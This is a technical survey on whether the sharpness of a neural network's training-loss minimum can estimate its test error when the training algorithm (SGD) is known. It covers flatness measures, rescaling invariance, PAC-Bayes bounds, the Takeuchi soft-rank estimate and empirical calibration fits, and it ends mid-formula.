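# Sharpness as an estimate of test error when the training algorithm is known

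## The question and the terms it needs

Sharpness is how fast a neural network's training loss rises when its weights move slightly away from the values they reached in training. The training loss measures how wrong the network's answers are on its training examples, and training is the process of reducing it. The network is at a flat minimum if the loss hardly changes and at a sharp one if it rises steeply. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima make fewer mistakes on new data, and some have tried to estimate how many a network will make from its sharpness, using only the training data.

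Engineers need an estimate of test error because large networks often get every training example right, and a training error of zero doesn't show how well they will do on other examples. The usual estimate comes from a validation set, meaning labelled examples that the engineer holds back from training and uses only to count mistakes. This works well. If a classifier gets 14% of 10,000 held-back images wrong, chance differences in which images were held back typically shift that figure by only about a third of a percentage point in either direction.

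A validation set of 10,000 labelled images uses data that could have gone into training. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) also describes a validation set as a post hoc measurement that gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes, meaning why its models do well on data they have not seen. An engineer who learns that one network misclassifies 14% of new images and another 90% still doesn't know what caused the difference or what to expect from a third network. A good theory would predict both error rates from the data and how the networks were trained.

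### One classifier and its vocabulary

Those two numbers come from a real experiment, which will be the running example. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network, a smaller version of the image classifier Inception, had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training image. After training, it correctly classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images.

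The **test error** of a model is its error rate on fresh data from the same source as its training data. It is also called population error, true error or true risk. The source is called the data distribution, and it includes the rule that labels the images. Nobody can compute the test error exactly, because nobody has every image the source could produce, but the 14.25% of test images that this network got wrong is a close estimate. The **generalization gap** is test error minus training error. A network that **interpolates**, as this one does, fits every training example exactly, so its training error is zero and its gap equals its test error.

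The network is also **overparameterized**, which informally means that it has more parameters than training examples. But the number of parameters is a poor basis for a theorem, because the same set of functions can often be written with few parameters or with many. For example, a stack of purely linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. Gastpar and colleagues therefore define overparameterization in terms of learning. In their theorems, a setting is overparameterized if no algorithm can learn every distribution under consideration from the available sample. Intuitively, too many labelings of the unseen images remain compatible with the training set.

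A **training algorithm** here is the whole procedure that turns a dataset into a model. The procedure for the running example was stochastic gradient descent, or **SGD**. It takes a small random batch of training images, works out in which direction each weight should move to lower the loss on that batch, moves all the weights a little that way, and repeats. In symbols, if $w_k$ are the weights after $k$ steps, $B_k$ is the batch, $f_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate,

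$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha \, \frac{1}{|B_k|} \sum_{i \in B_k} \nabla f_i(w_k).$$

In practice, the weights start at small random values, which is called **random initialisation**. Two runs with different random draws end at different weights, even on the same data. "SGD from random initialisation" also needs a fixed learning rate, batch size and stopping rule before it describes a single algorithm. Zhang and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1, shrank it by 5% after each pass through the data, and used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

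### From flat minima to random labels

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made the case for flatness in the mid-1990s. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, they define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. At a sharp minimum, each weight needs many digits of precision, because a small change ruins the fit. At a flat minimum, many of the weights need only a few digits, so the network takes fewer bits to describe. The minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest description of the data, then suggests that the flat network should generalize better.

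Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built an algorithm that searches for flat regions. In the longer version of the work, *Flat Minima* (1997), they tested it on a toy task with 200 noisy training points, where no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten networks trained the ordinary way ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that floor, and ten trained for flatness ended at most 0.25 points above it. The theory behind the algorithm assumes, as they state, that one can model the data source without knowing every weight exactly. If that is false for some source, the theory gives no reason to prefer flat networks there.

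The idea came back two decades later, when engineers wanted to speed up training by spreading much larger batches over many processors, but the resulting networks did worse on new data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that scales the step for each weight separately. They ran each experiment five times from different random starting points and reported the averages. Large batches lowered test accuracy on all six networks, by between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points. They also led to sharper minima. Within a tiny box around the trained weights, the loss could rise roughly 9 to 220 times as much for the large-batch networks.

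The large-batch network was sharper and less accurate every time, but a larger difference in sharpness did not always come with a larger loss of accuracy. On handwritten digits, the large-batch network was about 170 times as sharp as its partner and lost 0.2 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph task with 100 classes, one large-batch network was only about 9 times as sharp and lost 3.1 points. These are different networks on different data, so there is no reason to expect a simple formula relating sharpness to test error, but estimating test error from a sharpness value would require one.

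Researchers also disagreed about the cause of the accuracy gap. A larger batch means fewer updates per pass through the data, and *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposed training for longer. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting the number of updates can close the gap completely. Other experimenters trained on the large ImageNet dataset with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. So batch size changes several things at once, and the link between sharp minima and poor accuracy might be partly a by-product of stopping training too soon.

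In the same year as the large-batch work, Zhang and colleagues ran the second half of the running example. They replaced the true labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random classes and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again reached 100% training accuracy, after only modestly longer training. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would get. They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. They trained on 50,000 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 2,352. The proof therefore requires 102,352 weights, and their network had about sixteen times as many.

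This result seriously weakened the standard explanation of generalization, which relies on capacity: how flexible a class of models is, or how many different labelings it can fit. Capacity depends on the architecture and at most also on the images, so it is the same in both runs, yet the gap is 14 points with the true labels and 90 with the random ones. A limit on the gap based on capacity alone must hold for the random labels too, so it can't go below about 90 points, which makes it useless for the true labels. Explanations based only on the algorithm fail for the same reason, since both runs used the same algorithm. Zhang and colleagues make this point about uniform stability, a measure of how much a training procedure's output can change in the worst case when one training example changes. An explanation of the difference between the two gaps must therefore involve the labels or the trained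 weights. Sharpness at least meets this requirement, because it is measured at the trained weights.

The experiment is consistent with classical learning theory. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the theory guarantees a small gap when the class of models is simple. When the class is rich, it guarantees neither a small gap nor a large one, and the class may still do well on the distributions that people care about. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that an informative account needs something beyond the architecture, such as the size of the weights, the geometry of the data or the bias of the algorithm. Many proposals now hold that training selects, among the models that fit the data, one that is simple or smooth in some sense. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem linking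 such properties of a single model to generalization in the way that the classical theorems link capacity to it. The same objection applies to the old argument that flat minima have short descriptions and therefore low error.

Zhang and colleagues note that when a linear model has more weights than examples, the loss has the same curvature at every solution that fits the data, so sharpness can't distinguish the solutions that generalize from those that don't. The training algorithm determines which solution it reaches. If SGD starts from zero weights and fits the data, it reaches the solution with the shortest weight vector. Even that length is a poor guide to test error. When the researchers changed how they preprocessed images of handwritten digits, the length rose from about 220 to 390 and the test error halved.

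### Correlations, bounds and estimates

Claims that sharpness "predicts" generalization run together at least four different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

The loosest claim is that a **generalization measure**, a number computed from a trained model and its training data and meant to track test error, correlates with test error across some group of networks. Whether it does depends on the group. In the experiments of *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026), sharper networks had larger gaps between test and training loss when only the batch size varied, as the flat-minima idea predicts. The pattern did not hold across optimizers. Networks trained with an optimizer called Lion were the flattest, with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) between 0.6 and 1.7, against 9 to 103 for Adam and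 SGD with momentum. But they had the widest loss gap, 0.52 to 0.58 against 0.18 to 0.32, though their test error was no higher than Adam's. Whether sharpness tracks generalization can therefore depend on whether generalization means the gap in loss or the error rate.

A **generalization bound** is a proved upper limit on test error that holds with high probability over the draw of the training data. A bound is valid if it holds with the stated probability, which is easy to achieve when the bound is loose. Suppose a bound for the true-label network is 95%. The network's test error is about 14%, so the bound holds, but it is worthless because guessing gets only 90% of images wrong. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. A bound of 60% would be valid and not vacuous, but still of little use for deciding whether to rely on the network.

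A bound is **tight** if it is close to the actual test error, such as 16% here. An **estimator** is a rule that guesses the test error without held-out data, and it is accurate if its guess is close to the actual error, whether above or below it. A guess of 13% would be an accurate estimate but not a valid bound, because the true figure is higher.

Tight bounds and accurate estimators are nearly interchangeable, as Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) explain in the conference version of their paper. A tight bound is already an accurate estimate. If an estimator is reliably within 2 percentage points of the true error, adding 2 points to its estimate gives a valid bound that is at most 4 points too high. A correlation can't be converted this way, because a measure could rank a hundred networks perfectly and still leave open whether the best of them errs on 5% of new images or 50%.

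A bound that is tight for one network on one dataset may not be tight for others. To call an algorithm **estimable**, we also have to say how accurate the estimator is, with what probability, and over which set of data distributions, and the theorems depend on these details.

### The suggestion about SGD

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, by Yiding Jiang and co-authors, tested more than a dozen proposed measures. Gastpar and colleagues, whose own title answers that one, read the results as showing that none of the measures gives tight bounds in every case, and asked whether better mathematics could produce one that does. They prove that it can't in overparameterized settings if the estimator uses only the training data and the trained model and has to work for every algorithm.

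The proof uses a kind of algorithm that ignores its training data and always outputs the same model. Because the model never adapted to the training set, that set works as a fresh test set. Anyone who knows this can use the training error as an excellent estimate of the test error. Someone who sees only the finished model and its perfect training score can't tell whether it was already correct before training or was adjusted to fit the examples. So knowing the algorithm might help a great deal in estimating test error.

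Gastpar and colleagues use sharpness as an example, writing that sharpness-based measures fail for all algorithms together, yet "might be a good estimator when just considering SGD from random initialization" (the conference version's wording differs slightly). This claim is a single sentence with no experiment or proof to support it, and the paper's next theorem limits how much knowing the algorithm can help. In a follow-up, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues studied more broadly which algorithms allow tight bounds at all.

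A "good estimator" must give a number close to the test error, whereas most of the older work on flat minima offered a correlation. Whether sharpness can be a good estimator for SGD depends partly on whether the theorems allow an accurate estimator once the algorithm is known, or rule one out for any algorithm that learns well. It also depends on how SGD affects sharpness. If the learning rate and batch size largely determine how sharp the final network is, its sharpness may reflect those settings more than anything the network learned from the labels. Experiments on networks that people have actually trained can show whether sharpness moves with the test error when the algorithm is held fixed and the data changes.

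## Measuring sharpness and turning it into an error estimate

Sharpness might estimate test error for SGD, but this requires choosing a measure of sharpness and a way to convert it into an error rate. Researchers mostly use four measures, each of which can give very different values for the same function. A measure must be corrected for this before it can serve as an estimate.

### Four measures

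Let $L(w)$ be the training loss at weights $w$, and let $H$ be its Hessian at $w$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small change $\delta$ in the weights raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$. The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions.

The **largest Hessian eigenvalue**, $\lambda_{\max}(H)$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. For the network in the running example, $H$ would have about 2.7 trillion entries, so researchers don't write it out. Instead, software can run the backward pass of training twice to multiply $H$ by any vector. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $H$ and rescales it to length 1. The vector turns towards the steepest direction, and the factor by which $H$ stretches it approaches the largest eigenvalue.

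Computing the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is difficult for large language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues explain in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) that the calculation can take hundreds of iterations and may not converge, and that the fast attention code in these models often doesn't support a second backward pass. Most studies have therefore used models with around 10 million weights. Kalra and colleagues instead find the smallest learning rate $\alpha_c$ at which the next training step would raise the loss, and report $2/\alpha_c$, the "critical sharpness". On a parabola with curvature $\lambda$, a gradient step raises the loss exactly when the learning rate exceeds $2/\lambda$, so the critical sharpness equals the curvature. To find $\alpha_c$, they double or halve a guess until they have a value on each side of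 it, then narrow the range, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss. This let them measure critical sharpness in a language model with 7 billion weights. For plain gradient descent on a roughly quadratic loss, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it can fall well below the largest one.

The **Hessian trace** is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it measures total curvature over all directions. Researchers estimate it by drawing a vector $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, computing $v^\top H v$, and averaging over many draws. The Hessian depends on which examples go into the loss, so *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses the same batches for every model it compares. It also divides the trace by the number of weights.

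The other two measures need no second derivatives. The **worst loss within a small radius** $\rho$ is

$$S_{\max}(w) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w).$$

Keskar and colleagues used a version of this, with a tiny box in place of the ball, for their large-batch networks. Finding the maximum takes gradient ascent on the loss. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant that sets the step size automatically and usually converges within 20 steps.

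The **average loss under random weight noise** is

$$S_{\text{avg}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(w+\delta)\big] - L(w).$$

This is the simplest to compute: add noise to the weights, evaluate the loss, and average over several draws.

At a minimum of the training loss, the worst-case measure is close to $\frac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}(H)$ for small $\rho$, and the average measure is close to $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{Tr}(H)$ for small $\sigma$. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the gradient dominates the worst-case measure, which then mostly reflects the remaining slope. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the gradient cancels out of the average measure.

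### The same function at two sharpness values

Consider a network with two weights, $f(x) = abx$, and a single training example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. With the loss $L = (ab-1)^2/2$, every pair with $ab = 1$ is a minimum, and all these pairs compute the same function, $f(x) = x$. The Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-1 \\ 2ab-1 & a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

At a minimum the off-diagonal entries equal 1 and the determinant is $a^2b^2 - 1 = 0$. One eigenvalue is therefore zero, for the direction along the curve $ab = 1$, and the other equals the trace, $a^2 + b^2$. The weights $(1, 1)$ give 2 and the weights $(10, 0.1)$ give 100.01. The other measures differ by a similar factor:

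| Measure | $a=1,\ b=1$ | $a=10,\ b=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst rise in loss within radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Average rise in loss under noise of 0.1 per weight | 0.010 | 0.50 |

The two networks make identical predictions on every input, so they have the same test error.

The general argument comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). It applies to networks with rectifier units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant doesn't change the network's output. Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian at a minimum isn't zero, this rescaling can make its largest eigenvalue and its trace arbitrarily large. In deep networks,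 it can do this to many eigenvalues at once.

The worst-loss measure fails differently. One can shrink the first layer until all its weights fit inside the radius $\rho$. The search for the worst loss then includes a network whose first layer is zero, which gives the same output for every input, so the measure is high. The original idea of a flat minimum as a large connected region of low loss also fails, because that region has infinite volume around every minimum. In the two-weight network, the region is an infinitely long strip along the curve $ab = 1$.

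These proofs show that sharpness alone can't determine test error across all possible weights. They don't show that training ever produces a network like $(10, 0.1)$. The minimum that training reaches depends on the starting weights and the learning rate. Still, a sharpness value is hard to interpret if it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### Three repairs

**Adaptive sharpness** scales the noise on each weight to the size of that weight. A weight of 10 then gets a hundred times as much noise as a weight of 0.1. In terms of the Hessian, this replaces $H$ with

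$$H_{\text{ad}} = \operatorname{diag}(|w|)\, H\, \operatorname{diag}(|w|).$$

For the two-weight network, every entry of $H_{\text{ad}}$ is 1 at every minimum, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function. They check that this result covers the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers, two common kinds of image network.

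Sharpness depends on the scale of the outputs. If a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its outputs by 100 shrinks both the cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers) and its sharpness towards zero, but the predicted classes and the error rate stay the same. One fix is to divide the outputs by their standard deviation across the classes before measuring sharpness.

**Relative flatness** multiplies the curvature in a layer by the size of that layer's weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed such a measure in response to the rescaling argument. In the two-weight network, the curvature along $b$ is $a^2$, and multiplying it by $b^2$ gives 1 at every minimum.

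The shortcut that people use to compute relative flatness can bring the problem back. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines the version for a classifier's last layer. Let $\phi$ be the layer's input, $W$ its weight matrix with one row per class, $p$ the predicted probabilities, and $P = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. The exact quantity and the usual shortcut, which is an upper bound on it, are

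$$\|\phi\|^2 \operatorname{Tr}(W^\top P W) \;\le\; \|W\|_F^2\,\|\phi\|^2\,(1 - \|p\|^2).$$

Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ shifts all the outputs equally, so the predicted probabilities don't change. The right side can grow without limit while the left side stays the same. Even setting one class's row to zero, a common convention, doubles the shortcut on average compared with the version whose rows average to zero. Opazo fixes this by subtracting the mean row first.

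**Fisher-based sharpness** compares the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the weights change. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) calls a minimum flat if the curvature in every direction is at most a fixed multiple of the Fisher matrix's value in that direction. If the squared loss is treated as a Gaussian model with variance 1, the two matrices are equal at every minimum of the two-weight network, so the multiple is always 1. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) instead uses the entropy of the Hessian's spectrum.

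Removing the scale problem doesn't settle whether flat minima are good, so anyone who uses an invariant measure still has to justify its link to test error. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) measure the distance between two sets of weights by how much their losses on individual examples differ, which is reasonable and unaffected by rescaling. With this measure, they find that, given enough data, the trained network's losses are closer to those of the best network when the minimum is sharper.

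### PAC-Bayes bounds

One route from sharpness to a number for test error is the **PAC-Bayes bound**. It concerns a network with random noise on its weights. Before looking at the data, one fixes a distribution $P$ over weights, called the prior. After training, one chooses a distribution $Q$, usually the trained weights plus noise. With probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, every choice of $Q$ satisfies

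$$\text{test error of } Q \;\le\; \text{training error of } Q + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\gamma)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The errors here are averages over the noise, and $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. If $Q$ is Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ around the trained weights $w$, and $P$ is noise of the same size around the starting weights $w_0$, then

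$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{\|w - w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Sharpness affects this complexity term through $\sigma$. A flat network keeps its training error low under a lot of noise, so $\sigma$ can be large, which makes the term small.

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, the trained weights lie at a squared distance of 100 from the starting weights, and the network still fits the training data with noise of 0.1 on every weight. The complexity term is $100/(2 \times 0.01) = 5{,}000$. The logarithm adds only about 14 for a 5% chance of failure. The square root of $5{,}000/100{,}000$ is 0.22, so the bound is about 22 percentage points above the training error. If a sharper network tolerates noise of only 0.05, the complexity term is 20,000 and the bound is about 45 points above the training error.

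The true-label network of the running example got 14.25% of test images wrong, so a bound of 22% would be valid but not tight. For the complexity term to add only 2 points to the bound, it would have to fall to 40. At the same distance, that requires a network that tolerates noise of about 1.1 on every weight. Even noise of 0.1 is a lot to tolerate, because across 1.65 million weights it moves the weight vector by about 128, while training moved it by only 10.

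The network that fitted random labels shows why the quantities in the bound have to change with the data. Its test error is about 90%, so a valid bound must be at least that high. If the noisy network still fitted the random labels, the complexity term would have to be about 81,000 or more, 16 times the figure in the example. The weights would then have to lie much further from their starting values, tolerate much less noise, or both.

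*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) turns this bound into generalization measures. One divides the squared distance from the starting weights by $4\sigma^2$, which moves the 2 from under the root into the complexity term. Another drops the distance and keeps only $1/\sigma^2$, which measures sharpness alone. This loses information because, as the thesis *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) explains, the bound has two terms and sharpness controls only one of them. Two networks that tolerate the same noise get different bounds if one has moved further from its starting weights.

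The bound applies to the noisy network, but an engineer normally deploys the one without noise. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced a training method that seeks out flat regions, handles this by assuming that random noise doesn't lower the test error. This is plausible for a well-trained network but hard to check without test data. The bound must also account for any choice of the prior's noise level made after seeing the data. The proof in the same paper fixes a list of levels in advance and splits the allowed failure probability $\gamma$ among them, giving the $j$th level a share of $6\gamma/(\pi^2 j^2)$. Even the hundredth level adds only about 10 to the complexity term.

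Rescaling increases the complexity term much more. Suppose the prior for the two-weight network is centred at zero. At $(10, 0.1)$ the squared distance from zero is 50 times as large as at $(1, 1)$, and the tolerated $\sigma^2$ is 50 times smaller, so the complexity term is about 2,500 times as large for the same function. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that such bounds remain sensitive to rescaling and aren't tight for arbitrary networks. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) handles rescaling by deriving a scale-invariant notion of flatness from PAC-Bayes. The Fisher-based paper also proves a PAC-Bayes bound, with the prior centred on the starting weights, but the bound gets worse as the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix shrinks. In the two-weight network that eigenvalue is zero at every minimum.

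A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any way of choosing the weights from the data, but knowing the training algorithm helps in choosing the prior. If the starting weights are known, $P$ can be centred there, so that the bound penalizes only the distance the weights moved during training. This version uses some information about the training run that is in neither the training data nor the trained model. *Position* (2025), which argues that many generalization measures are fragile, lists PAC-Bayes bounds among the "algorithm-aware" certificates and notes that non-vacuous ones for deep networks came from optimizing the noise distribution.

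### The Takeuchi criterion and the soft rank

Statisticians also use curvature to estimate the generalization gap, whereas PAC-Bayes gives an upper bound on it. This approach goes back to the **Takeuchi information criterion** of 1976.

Let $w^*$ be the weights that minimize the loss on the whole data distribution, and $\hat w$ the weights that minimize it on $n$ training examples. At $w^*$ the gradient of the population loss is zero. The training gradient there, $g$, isn't, because it averages over a random sample. Its mean is zero and its covariance is $C/n$, where $C$ is the covariance of the gradient for a single example. If the loss is close to quadratic with Hessian $H$, training moves the weights from $w^*$ by

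$$\hat w - w^* \approx -H^{-1}g.$$

This move lowers the training loss by $\frac{1}{2}g^\top H^{-1}g$. It raises the population loss by the same amount, because it leads away from that loss's minimum. At $w^*$ itself the two losses are equal on average. The expected gap between them at $\hat w$ is therefore the sum of the two changes:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \approx \mathbb{E}[g^\top H^{-1} g] = \frac{1}{n}\operatorname{Tr}(C H^{-1}).$$

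The formula contains the *inverse* of the Hessian, so with $C$ fixed a sharper minimum has a smaller gap. But $C$ isn't fixed. Shoham and colleagues show that $C = H$ if two conditions hold. The network must be calibrated, meaning that predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Its errors and its confidence must also be uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, adds its coefficient $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. If $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ are the eigenvalues without the penalty and $\lambda$ is small, the result is

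$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \approx \frac{1}{n}\operatorname{Tr}\big(H(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda}.$$

The sum is the **soft rank** of the Hessian. An eigenvalue much larger than $\lambda$ contributes nearly 1 and one much smaller contributes nearly 0, so the soft rank roughly counts the directions in which the data rather than the penalty determine the weights. With 50,000 examples, a soft rank of 5,000 gives an expected gap of 0.1. This is a gap in loss, so it still needs converting into an error rate.

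The soft rank also largely avoids the scale problem. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the two-weight network has a soft rank of 0.995 at $(1,1)$ and 0.9999 at $(10, 0.1)$. Shoham and colleagues add that the rescaling argument fails once training includes weight decay, because rescaling changes the penalty without changing the function. Here the penalty is proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$.

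Real networks usually aren't calibrated, and $C$ is then only roughly proportional to the Fisher matrix $F$, which stands in for the Hessian. For this case the estimate becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(C)}{\operatorname{Tr}(F)}\cdot\operatorname{Tr}\big(F(F+\lambda I)^{-1}\big).$$

The ratio in the middle compares the network's squared error with its uncertainty, and it is close to 1 for a calibrated network.

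To test this, Shoham and colleagues trained two fully connected networks and a small convolutional one on three image datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10). They varied the number of training examples (5,000, 10,000 or 20,000), the weight decay, the batch size and the learning rate, and trained each network for 200,000 steps with Adam. They computed several measures from the training data and used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare each measure's ranking of the networks with their ranking by loss gap. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if the rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.84 for the soft rank, 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue.

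Computing the full soft rank requires the whole matrix, so they also tried approximations. Keeping only the diagonal scored 0.68. KFAC, which treats layers separately and factors each layer's block into two small matrices, scored 0.78.

These results are strong, but the networks were small. The researchers shrank the images to 7 by 7 grey pixels. With 49 inputs, 70 hidden units and 10 outputs, the smaller fully connected network has about 4,200 weights, fewer than the number of examples in the smallest training set. The network in the running example has 33 times as many weights as examples. The Takeuchi formula describes the limit in which the number of examples grows and the network stays the same size, so it should do best on small networks with plenty of data.

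The ranking also doesn't give the size of the gap, because the formula needs the ratio $\operatorname{Tr}(C)/\operatorname{Tr}(F)$. When Shoham and colleagues computed this ratio on test data, the estimates of the gap were good. On training data, the ratio stops being useful once the network overfits. They prove that if the network gives every training example's correct class a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, the ratio on the training set is at most $2\epsilon$. If that probability is at least 99%, the ratio is at most 0.02 and the formula predicts almost no gap. On new images, the same network makes mistakes with high confidence, so the ratio can be very large.

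The estimator therefore fails for networks that fit their training data confidently, where an engineer most needs an estimate. Shoham and colleagues accept this and conclude that the gap can't be determined from training data when a network overfits. They connect this to the impossibility results of Gastpar and colleagues. Only the soft-rank factor remains measurable, and in Shoham and colleagues' experiments it ranked networks less well as overfitting increased.

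This method assumes that the training algorithm finds a minimum of the training loss plus weight decay, and that this minimum is close to the one for the whole data distribution. Weight decay is the only setting of the algorithm that appears in the formula. The learning rate, batch size and starting weights matter only if they change which minimum training reaches.

### Calibration on similar networks

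An engineer can also skip the theory by training a few dozen networks with the same procedure, measuring the sharpness and test error of each, and fitting a curve that predicts test error from sharpness. The engineer can then measure a new network's sharpness and use the curve to predict its test error. This method requires held-out labels for the networks used in the fit, but not a tight bound or a calibrated network.

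Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, carried out the fitting step, with the gap in loss as the target. For each combination of architecture, dataset and optimizer, they varied the training settings, kept the networks with a low training loss, and fitted

$$\text{gap} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{sharpness} + \beta_C \cdot \text{complexity}.$$

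They tried four measures of sharpness, all adaptive, and four of complexity. One complexity measure was the length of the weight vector. Another was the "function norm", the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of reference inputs, which doesn't depend on how the network is parameterized. The table gives the share of the variation in the gap that the fitted line explains ($R^2$), where 1 is a perfect fit. "Small-scale" sharpness is the trace of the adaptive Hessian. "Large-scale" sharpness is the average rise in loss when each weight gets random noise half as large as the weight, up to a constant factor.

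| Networks in the fit | Small-scale, weight length | Large-scale, weight length | Large-scale, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| VGG13 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| ResNet18 without normalization layers | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| WideResNet without normalization layers | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Four architectures pooled | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Architectures and optimizers pooled | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

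Within one training procedure, sharpness can fit test error very well. The quality of the fit depends much more on the size of the noise added to the weights than on whether sharpness is measured by the trace or the largest eigenvalue, which usually gave similar results. This is a difficulty for theories of sharpness that use only the Hessian, because the Hessian describes the loss for very small changes in the weights.

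Pooling networks from different procedures often ruins the fit. With large-scale sharpness and the length of the weight vector, $R^2$ is 0.98 for ResNet18 alone and 0.95 for VGG13 alone, but only 0.17 for the pool of four architectures. With the function norm instead of the weight length, the fit stays good across architectures but not across optimizers. In the pool of architectures and optimizers, the measures could still rank the networks, though a single line could no longer predict their gaps. Cheng and colleagues found that when one network in a pair had both lower large-scale sharpness and a lower function norm, it had the larger gap in only 6.6% of cases.

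The good fits are encouraging for the suggestion about SGD, with two reservations. First, $R^2$ measures how well the line matches the networks it was fitted to, but an estimator has to work on new networks. Second, Cheng and colleagues varied the training settings and kept the dataset fixed within each single-procedure fit. If "the training algorithm" includes the learning rate and batch size, they compared many algorithms on one dataset, whereas the suggestion is about using a single algorithm on different datasets. Calibration assumes that the new network was trained with the same procedure and on similar data, so a curve fitted only to networks trained on true labels gives no evidence about networks trained on random ones.

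### Test prediction variance

All of these measures use noise that the researcher chooses. Arpit (2025), in *TPV*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, asks how much a trained network's predictions vary under noise that actually occurs, such as the noise of SGD itself. The **test prediction variance** is

$$\text{TPV} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}\big[\|f_{w+\delta}(x) - f_w(x)\|^2\big] \approx \operatorname{Tr}(G\Sigma).$$

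Here $x$ is a test input, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise $\delta$, and $G$ is the average of $J(x)^\top J(x)$, where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. No labels enter the formula. If the noise has mean zero and the true labels contain no errors, the expected squared test error of the noisy network is approximately

$$\text{TPV} + \mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_w(x) - f^*(x))^2\big],$$

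where $f^*$ is the true labelling function. The second term is the error of the network without noise. It usually makes up most of what an engineer wants to know, and TPV doesn't measure it.

For SGD near a minimum of the squared loss, with learning rate $\alpha$ and batches of $|B|$ examples, Arpit derives

$$\text{TPV} \approx \frac{\alpha s^2}{2|B|}\operatorname{Tr}(H),$$

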